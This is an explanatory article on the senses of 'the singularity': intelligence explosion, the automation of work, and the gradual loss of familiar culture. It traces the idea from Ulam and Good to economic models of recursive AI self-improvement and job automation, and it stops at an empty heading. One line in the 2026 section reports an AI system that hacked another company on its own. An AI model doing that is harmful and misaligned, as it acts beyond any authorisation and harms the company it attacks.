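# Automation, the singularity and the gradual loss of familiar culture

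## What people have meant by "the singularity"

In writing about technology, the singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which human life as people know it ends, or after which nobody can predict what comes next. Writers have used the name for several different predictions. The most common today is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, so that capability rises faster and faster. Another is the automation of work to the point where machines do most of what keeps a society going. A third is the gradual loss of familiar culture, meaning the practices, skills, stories, roles and expectations that a living generation recognises and knows how to take part in. On this view, the loss could happen well before any machine did anything dramatic.

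Each of these could happen without the others, at least for a while. A laboratory might automate its own research while schools and shops carry on much as before, and whole ways of life have vanished in the past without superhuman machines. Someone who says the singularity is near, already here, or a fantasy therefore claims very little unless they specify which one they mean.

### A conversation with von Neumann

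The first known use of "singularity" for a turning point in human history is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on early electronic computing. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote it. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". These seemed, he wrote, to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

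In von Neumann's remark, technology speeds up, the mode of life changes with it, and human affairs in their familiar form come to an end. He doesn't mention a superhuman machine, though he could have predicted one from his own work. In his last years he was developing a theory of automata and comparing computers with the nervous system, but Ulam describes that work separately. Ulam also says that von Neumann's main interest after science was history, which fits the tone of the remark better than the work on automata does.

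In the sentence just before his remark about the singularity, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop valuing abstract scientific achievement, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". This is a fear about culture, because it means that what one generation cares about most might mean nothing to a later one. Ulam does not say that the two ideas came up in the same conversation.

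Ulam's remark is too slight to support a theory. He was paraphrasing a conversation after his friend's death, and he does not say which of them brought up the word. He gives no mechanism or date. The phrase may also be partly a mathematicians' joke, since "essential singularity" is a technical term for a kind of point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite.

### How the meaning moved to machines

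The idea of a superhuman machine came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who was writing about such machines a few years after Ulam's memoir. Good (1962) expected that with their help medicine would leap forward every month and that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He listed unemployment among the side effects and attributed it to the efficiency of "low-grade robots" that the main machines would design.

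Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good did not use the word "singularity" in this argument. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

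Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected Ulam's term with Good's machine in a 1983 magazine article, and then at greater length in a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In the paper he forecast that technology would create entities more intelligent than humans, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen: computers could "wake up", large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people and computers could become very closely linked, or biology could be used to improve the human brain. Once such entities existed, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The best comparison he could find was the rise of humankind among the animals.

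Vinge knew that he was changing the meaning. He quoted Ulam's sentence in full and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His definition therefore excludes the case of a society overwhelmed by changes it cannot absorb, although that is close to what Ulam had described.

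He did expect upheaval in work and culture along the way, as symptoms of the approaching singularity. Machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Ideas would spread ever faster, and even radical ones would soon be commonplace. He recalled that when he began writing, a new idea could take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. Much of the later disagreement is about whether these changes are symptoms of the singularity or the singularity itself.

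Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to a much larger public with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which technology, like biological evolution before it, uses the tools of each stage to build the next and so keeps speeding up. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, or about 20,000 years' worth, compared with roughly 20 for the whole twentieth century. The arithmetic is correct, but the doubling is a weak assumption because there is no agreed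 unit for measuring "progress" across a century.

Kurzweil also expects people to survive the singularity, in altered form. He predicts that humans will merge with their technology until no distinction remains between person and machine, creating "a world that is still human but that transcends our biological roots". He tells those who fear losing something vital that they are picturing the crude machines of the present. This at least responds to the worry about losing a way of life, which Good and Vinge mostly leave alone. But when Kurzweil quotes Ulam's report, he keeps the accelerating technology and the singularity and replaces the words "and changes in the mode of human life" with an ellipsis.

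### Yudkowsky's three schools

By the 2000s, "the singularity" had acquired many meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to sort them in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He identified three schools of thought and attributed to each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, mainly claims that technological change feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they saw in their own past. In the strong version, the acceleration follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

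Vinge's idea of the singularity is an event horizon. He argues that all social and technological progress so far has come from human brains, and that the future will be different in kind once something improves on those brains. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, just as a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to know where it would move. The analogy works for individual moves, but a weak player who can't predict any of them can still predict who will win.

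Yudkowsky placed himself in Good's school, the intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process runs at the speed of transistors and produces minds far beyond human level before physical limits stop it.

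Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. This contradicts the event horizon claim, that no one can outguess a greater mind. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because progress should far outpace the old curve once such minds do the research. These two claims also conflict with each other, since someone who holds the future to be absolutely unpredictable cannot consistently predict a rapid ascent to the limits of physical possibility. Much popular writing takes its dates from Kurzweil, its mystery from Vinge and its mechanism from Good, a mixture Yudkowsky complained of as "Singularity paste".

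He called Vinge's thesis the original meaning and credited Vinge with coining the word, but Ulam had used it a quarter of a century earlier. All three schools in his scheme sort predictions by what happens to technology or to intelligence. They include the other half of Ulam's description, the change in how people live, only as a consequence. The scheme therefore has no place for someone who thinks that this change is the important part and that it could come early and without superhuman minds.

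### The mathematical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. In the simplest case, its value goes to infinity. An example is x = 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date. A year before T, x is 1, six months before it is 2, and three months before it is 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before T. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every eighteen months, also becomes enormous, but its doubling time stays the same and its value is finite on every date.

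The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes how AI might in principle reach infinite intelligence in a finite time. He supposes that each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years. It thinks twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so there would be infinitely many generations within four years. Chalmers acknowledges that this is physically impossible because energy is finite. He keeps the name because human brains are probably far below the physical limits, and a fast climb towards those limits would resemble a singularity closely enough. He reserves the word for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite, and treats "ever-faster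 change with unpredictable results" as a looser usage.

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and self-described sceptic, objected to the name in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. A literal singularity in machine intelligence would need doubling times that shrink to zero, and Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect that. Moore's law amounts to growth of about 60% a year, which over fifty years gives 33 doublings, or a roughly ten-billion-fold increase, but this is ordinary exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. He added that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially, and that most curves that do still never reach infinity.

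Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed the last part in a comment under the post. Human population growth rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%, and over long stretches most measures of human output have grown faster than exponentially. Christiano agreed that this cannot continue forever. He thought the important question was whether economic growth could still reach 10% or 100% a year before it hit a limit, because most people would call that a singularity even if it didn't fit the mathematical definition.

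Felten is right about the word, and admitting it does little to weaken the theorists' case. Kurzweil had already conceded the point in the chapter at the Kurzweil Library, where he says that growth rates will stay finite and will only look like a rupture to people without enhancement. He is more vulnerable on his claim that the present is near the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend suddenly becomes noticeable. A reader named Kevin Kenny pointed out in the same comment thread that an exponential looks the same from every point on it, so the position of the knee depends on how the graph is drawn. Kurzweil's better defence is his claim that some trends are "double" exponentials, in which the growth rate itself grows. That acceleration doesn't depend on how the graph is drawn, but even a double exponential never becomes infinite at any particular date.

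None of this applies to the sense of the term in Ulam's memoir. Whether human affairs "as we know them" can continue depends on how fast things change compared with how fast people and institutions can adjust, and growth of a few per cent a year might be enough to end a way of life if it lasted a century. The statistician Cosma Shalizi goes further and claims that the singularity has already happened, in the Industrial Revolution.

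### The claims of 2026

Vinge had predicted that the notion would become commonplace, and in 2026 it did. The heads of several leading AI companies began to use the word in the present tense. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) collects the main statements. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he spoke days after his company's technology had hacked another company on its own. Elon Musk, who had been making the same case since January, wrote that AI is "already superhuman at many things". Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

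They did not all mean the same thing. Altman described the transition as one continuing exponential with no single tipping point, which puts him closer to Kurzweil than to Good. Musk used something like Vinge's test of superhuman ability, but required it only in "many things" rather than everything. Hassabis's reference to foothills implied that the singularity was approaching but had not arrived. By Good's standard the event had not happened because, as Axios reported, the industry had yet to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human help. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. None of these statements meant that human affairs as people know them had stopped. Axios added that even if AI advanced explosively inside the laboratories, daily life could take far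 longer to change, because companies have to redesign their work and people have to decide when to trust the systems.

Vinge had allowed for this sort of vagueness. In his notes for a *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he distinguished a hard takeoff, which is over in a very short time, from a soft one, which lasts for years and whose exact beginning and end people might dispute. A soft takeoff is reasonable to predict but very hard to refute while it is supposed to be under way. The men who announced it in 2026 run or founded companies whose value depends on people believing something of the kind.

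In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. On 21 November Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presented the views of six executives, researchers, futurists and philosophers, including Altman and Kurzweil, under the heading of the singularity. The next day Musk declared that superintelligence had indisputably arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he was responding to an Anthropic researcher who had announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture about the zeros of a function. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of such claims, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds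 learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

Musk and LeCun could both have their facts right. A system that can prove theorems and design better AI but cannot drive might still complete Good's loop of machines designing better machines. People would still have to do a large share of society's work, so LeCun's reply gives more reason to doubt the automation of work than to doubt an intelligence explosion.

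### Three predictions under one name

The automation of work has no settled label. The most convenient is "automation singularity", meaning the stage at which machines do most of the work that sustains a society, including the work of automating. Calum Chace's "economic singularity" is narrower and refers to the moment when there are no longer jobs for the great majority of people. The loss of familiar culture is the closest of the three to Ulam's report, and it does not require a takeover, meaning a relatively sudden seizure of control by AI systems.

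| Meaning | What changes | How fast | What a person would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI systems design their own successors, and capability climbs far past the human level | Hours or days in the hardest versions, years in the softest | Perhaps very little while the loop runs inside laboratories, then results that no human expert can follow |
| Automation singularity | Machines do most of the work that sustains a society, including the work of automating | Probably years or decades, since tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest | Fewer and fewer people behind the goods and services they use, and less call for their own labour |
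| Loss of familiar culture | The practices, skills, stories, roles and expectations that a living generation shares | Gradually, with no single date | Skills they learned stop mattering, and customs they grew up with no longer make sense to the people around them |

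## The singularity as an intelligence explosion

Good's argument required a machine that could out-think everyone at everything. The version that economists and AI researchers defend in 2026 requires only that AI systems become good at the research and development that produces AI systems, and that each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both trying to automate this research.

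### Going round the loop

Researchers at an AI company think of changes to how a model learns, write the code, run experiments and keep what works. An AI system that can do this work has an advantage over a human researcher, because the company can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. The copies look for better algorithms, training data and code. With these improvements, the same computers can run more copies, or more capable ones, which find the next improvement sooner.

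The automated research workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one research benchmark, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens for tasks that would take a researcher about a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

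Earlier technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips ran better chip-design software, for example, but people still did most of the designing. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the work that produces the next one. Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers working a tenth as fast, so it is reasonable to expect a large effect from adding millions more.

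### When the loop speeds up

A feedback loop can still slow down, because research in most fields gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. A growing workforce may therefore only keep progress steady. Economists describe this balance with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

If r is 2, a laboratory has to double its effort only once for every two doublings of software to keep software doubling at a steady pace. In a fully automated laboratory, effort doubles every time software does, because better software means more automated researchers. Effort therefore grows faster than a steady pace requires, and each doubling of software comes sooner than the last. If r is 0.8, a steady pace requires 1.25 doublings of effort for each doubling of software. The automated laboratory gets only one, so each doubling of software takes longer than the one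 before.

The usual equation is dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ, where A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

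In the examples below, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | About 40 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2, 24 | Almost 25 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r at 2, all doublings after the tenth would together take just over a month more, and the entire infinite series would take about 41 months. With r at 0.8, software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

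Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

This projection is weaker than it looks. Two of the three 90% intervals around Ho and Whitfill's estimates extend below 1. The projection also uses an average λ of 1.40, so doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists usually assume that large teams duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the important uncertainty is whether r exceeds 1 and would stay above it.

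### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

When r is above 1, the equation produces a mathematical singularity, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Nobody working on these models seems to expect a literal infinity, but many of them treat any growth faster than exponential as growth of this kind. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any date. If software improved at a rate proportional to A × log A, for example, its growth rate would keep rising, but its value would always be finite.

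Such cases are rare in the usual equations, but they become the norm once Ord accounts for the generation time, his term for the time it takes to go once round the loop. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI company has to design a system, train it and put it to work before that system can contribute to its successor. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however large the gains become. The total can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.

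The worked example shows why this is unlikely. With r at 2, the twentieth doubling would take about half a day, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Doublings that quick are still possible if one round of training brings many at once, but growth would then come in large steps and would not reach infinity.

Ord thinks a likely course has several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over and the generation time falls, the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off at some limit of hardware, data or intelligence itself. None of this makes the process safe, in his view. Even if AI only sped up research by a constant factor of ten, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

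He also concludes that measurements over a limited period can be evidence about whether a curve will reach infinity, but cannot settle the question without strong assumptions about the equation, because the answer depends on the curve's whole future course. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but the population's growth rate began to fall within about a decade of their paper.

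### Chips, factories and the wider economy

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI could improve AI software, design better chips, and work with robots to build more chips and the factories and mines needed to make them. The loops would probably start in that order, because software work is entirely digital and chip production involves a great deal of physical labour. The paper distinguishes three types of explosion by whether accelerating progress requires the first loop alone, the first two, or all three.

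| Type | What AI has to automate | Main delays | Rough odds of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training new models, which takes months | 50% | A factor of 10^12 |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Also adapting factories and printing new chips, which takes many months | 75% | A factor of 10^18 |
| Full-stack | All of this and the physical work of making chips | Also building new factories, which takes years | 90% | A factor of 10^23 |

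"Effective compute" is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. The odds are Forethought's own judgement. Forethought assumed that the relevant work is already fully automated and left out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The slowest type is also the most likely to accelerate, because production suffers less from diminishing returns than research does. If robots can build everything needed to make robots, doubling their number doubles the rate at which they can build more, as long as resources hold out. Any improvement in the robots then makes this growth accelerate. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop failed, though perhaps years later. The types would also favour different countries. A software explosion would concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms, probably in the United States,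 while a full-stack explosion would give a larger share to countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how such loops combine. Its model has many sectors, each with its own research, and two kinds of feedback. A discovery in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these feedbacks overcomes diminishing returns. In a simplified version where the strengths add up and the threshold is 1, a research loop with a strength of 0.6 and an economic loop with a strength of 0.5 would together produce explosive growth, though neither would alone.

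World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a plain equivalent of the condition, which is that each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output. In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that tasks resistant to automation do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. The required speed matters a great deal because most work in the wider economy is harder to automate than programming.

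### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, in which the general intelligence of artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond the human level. He thinks such a strong claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the growth to falter.

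One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the best-known example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson respond to this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They accept that returns diminish, but find that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1.

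The chip example supports their side. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, and over the same four decades or so the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which gives an r of around 5. But chipmakers also needed more and more money and equipment, and the estimates for AI have a similar weakness. As Chan and colleagues concede, AI software improved while computing power was growing very quickly, and some of the improvements are worth much more on large computers than on small ones. With a fixed stock of computers, r could be lower than the historical estimates.

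Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. A process with several necessary parts cannot go much faster than its slowest part, so speeding up most of AI research might achieve little. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this and finds two separate requirements behind the single number r. One is capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. The other is efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces from a given amount of computing power. Improving only efficiency leaves a growing number of automated researchers waiting for people to finish the remaining tasks, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power too thinly across more tasks.

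Progress accelerates in Tadepalli's model only if the returns on capability and efficiency are both above 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges are wide and extend well below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. That share is zero when efficiency progress is in its slowest fifth and 85% when it is in its fastest fifth, so better data on this rate would settle much of the question. The model also avoids an odd implication of simpler models, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading scientist.

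Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Software alone might produce one if small experiments reliably show what works in large models. Nobody outside the companies has the data to determine which is the case.

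A newer objection strengthens Thorstad's case. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that in the standard models, any number of researchers can work usefully at the same time. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Automated researchers would face the same problem, although they can share code and results far more easily than people can.

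The outcome then depends on how fast the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the explosion happens as in the standard models. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, it happens later and more gradually. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks some kind of explosion is probable, but he considers the usual evidence for one incomplete.

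Thorstad is right that there are physical limits, such as the size of transistors and the supply of energy, but this is his weakest objection to an intelligence explosion. It rules out infinite growth, which the theorists had already stopped claiming. Forethought's estimates in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* are very uncertain, but they allow for a trillionfold gain from software alone, and even a small fraction of that would be an enormous change.

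His last objection is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance in areas such as chess has improved at a roughly steady rate. He therefore expects large increases in resources to bring only modest increases in intelligence. Ord replies that this depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Since there is no agreed scale for intelligence, neither description is more correct. The loop depends on how much more research people get done with a slightly better model, which a company could measure.

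### What the evidence of 2026 shows

The companies report that AI does much more of their work than it did a year earlier. Anthropic says AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In September it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes on its own with only high-level human supervision, and they put the share in March at 1%. The figure covers one company, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Such a steep rise is still hard to dismiss, though it doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

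Other results are mixed. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to try next in research. Its Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. An automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at a main conference. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

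In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out whether this amounts to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more people or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a general score for AI models. They roughly estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

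They then estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was not clear that AI made programmers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which works out to only 2% to 4% a point.

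But the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The 15% figure depends on the assumption that AI software efficiency triples every year, about as fast as research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. An average over more than a year can also hide a recent rise, and the researchers think the effect of each extra point has been growing.

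The loop appears to exist and to be getting stronger, but it has probably not yet become self-sustaining. The evidence is not as strong as Thorstad demands, since the most careful estimates put the odds near even. But a roughly even chance of something this large is a good reason to prepare for it, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

### Ordinary life during an explosion

When the theorists discuss society, they focus mostly on how little time it would have to respond. Chan and colleagues expect medical cures and other benefits to arrive years or decades early. They also expect threats to develop faster than any defences that depend on slow physical work. For instance, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Companies or governments with the best AI systems could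 also gain so much power that existing checks on them stopped working.

None of this has to happen as soon as the loop accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The narrow capabilities could advance rapidly without the broad ones, because a computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, and systems learn best from that kind of feedback. AI might then solve old mathematical problems and discover new materials while messier kinds of work changed slowly. Even systems that surpassed people at everything would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators.

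The models cover little of how people would live through such a period. They represent people as research labour, or as part of the economic output that pays for more chips. No variable represents what a trade, a school or a local custom means to those who keep it going, so the models cannot predict whether a nurse or a bus driver would find a year in which AI software doubled five times much different from the year before.

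## The singularity as the automation of most work

How far machines take over ordinary work depends much more on how many jobs they can do and what they cost than on how intelligent the best of them is. For example, a bus driver might not notice a year of explosive progress in software unless it produced a machine that could drive the bus.

### A phrase with no agreed meaning

"Automation singularity" has no agreed meaning. *Automation Singularity*, an article by the Indian technology-services company Infosys, uses the phrase for "seamless collaboration between human and digital workers", where the digital workers are software bots that follow a company's routine procedures. Infosys expects the bots to help people do higher-level work rather than replace them. It thinks this singularity has already reached companies, while the technological singularity is still decades away.

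Economists have also used related terms for changes much larger than the automation of most work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, describes the technological singularity as a state in which the world economy and civilisation no longer need human input. This state is a possible end of an intelligence explosion, after machines have become better than people at every economically valuable task. The economist William Nordhaus uses "economic singularity" differently, to mean extreme growth that occurs when machines can easily substitute for people, according to *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024). People could still have jobs and be well paid under that kind of growth.

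In an automation singularity in the fuller sense, machines do most of the work that sustains a society, such as growing food, caring for the sick and repairing roads. They also do the work of automating, such as building and installing more machines. This requires machines that are competent at a very wide range of tasks and cheaper than the people who do them now. It doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since a machine no better than an average worker would be enough at the right price. It doesn't require self-improvement either, since robots that build and install more robots of the same design are already automating the work of automating.

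Trammell and Korinek (2023) show in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that full automation could come about without a large advance in what machines can do. Suppose a robot could already replace a worker but cost four times as much. Nobody would buy it at first, but if wages grew by 2% a year and the robot's price stayed the same, it would be worth buying after about 70 years. As long as machines that can do all work are possible at some price, rising wages eventually make them profitable.

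However, many people expect the two kinds of singularity to arrive together. In the Darden School of Business's *The AI Takeoff and Future of Work*, Korinek suggests that the first recursively self-improving AI system could be only six months away, and that it would suddenly put all cognitive jobs at risk. This prediction about the cause of the automation could be wrong even if the automation happened.

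### Chace's economic singularity

Calum Chace, who writes fiction and non-fiction about AI, says he coined the term "economic singularity" about ten years ago. It refers to automation making paid jobs disappear. In a 2025 article for Forbes, he expects people to keep working on projects they choose. In an earlier article, *Two Singularities*, he explains why he thinks the event deserves such a dramatic name. He believes capitalism and liberal democracy have served people very well, but he is not convinced they would still do so after automation, and he finds it very hard to see what should replace them.

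Economists have usually objected that automation has gone on for centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment, and that it creates wealth, which creates demand for new kinds of work. People who expect it to use up the available jobs are therefore committing the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do.

Chace mostly accepts the history but makes an exception for horses. The United States had about 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about two million horses now. He argues that earlier machines mainly replaced muscle, so people could move to work that needed their minds, but AI now competes for that work too. He also accepts that the economy would create new jobs, but sees no reason why people would get them. *Disbelieve?* (dw2, 2024) points out that even a new job such as robot repair engineer could go to a machine.

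According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Trammell and Korinek therefore warn that counting how many of today's tasks AI can do may make full automation look closer than it is. But they agree with Chace that the process ends in full automation, because people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do any new task that people could.

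The decline of horses is weaker evidence about human workers than Chace suggests. Horses could do few other jobs, whereas displaced workers can look for other work until machines match every human ability. Trammell and Korinek also note that total spending on horses has fluctuated without approaching zero. But by Chace's numbers the horse population fell by about 90%, so demand for an old-fashioned service can survive even when most of those who provided it are no longer needed.

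Chace's most distinctive claim is that mass unemployment would arrive suddenly, whereas many people imagine it growing slowly as machines eliminate one profession after another. He thinks almost everyone would keep finding work as long as some jobs still needed people, although they would have to change jobs faster and faster. When machines could do the last of those jobs too, an "avalanche" would take society from full employment to full unemployment.

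This may be a better description of what machines can do than of how quickly employers would use them. Chace himself says that human inertia slows automation, so he finds 2040 more plausible than the dates this decade suggested by the heads of AI companies. If firms adopt machines at different speeds, the avalanche would probably take years. Chace expects the economic singularity to come a few years before superintelligence.

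### Why the last tasks matter

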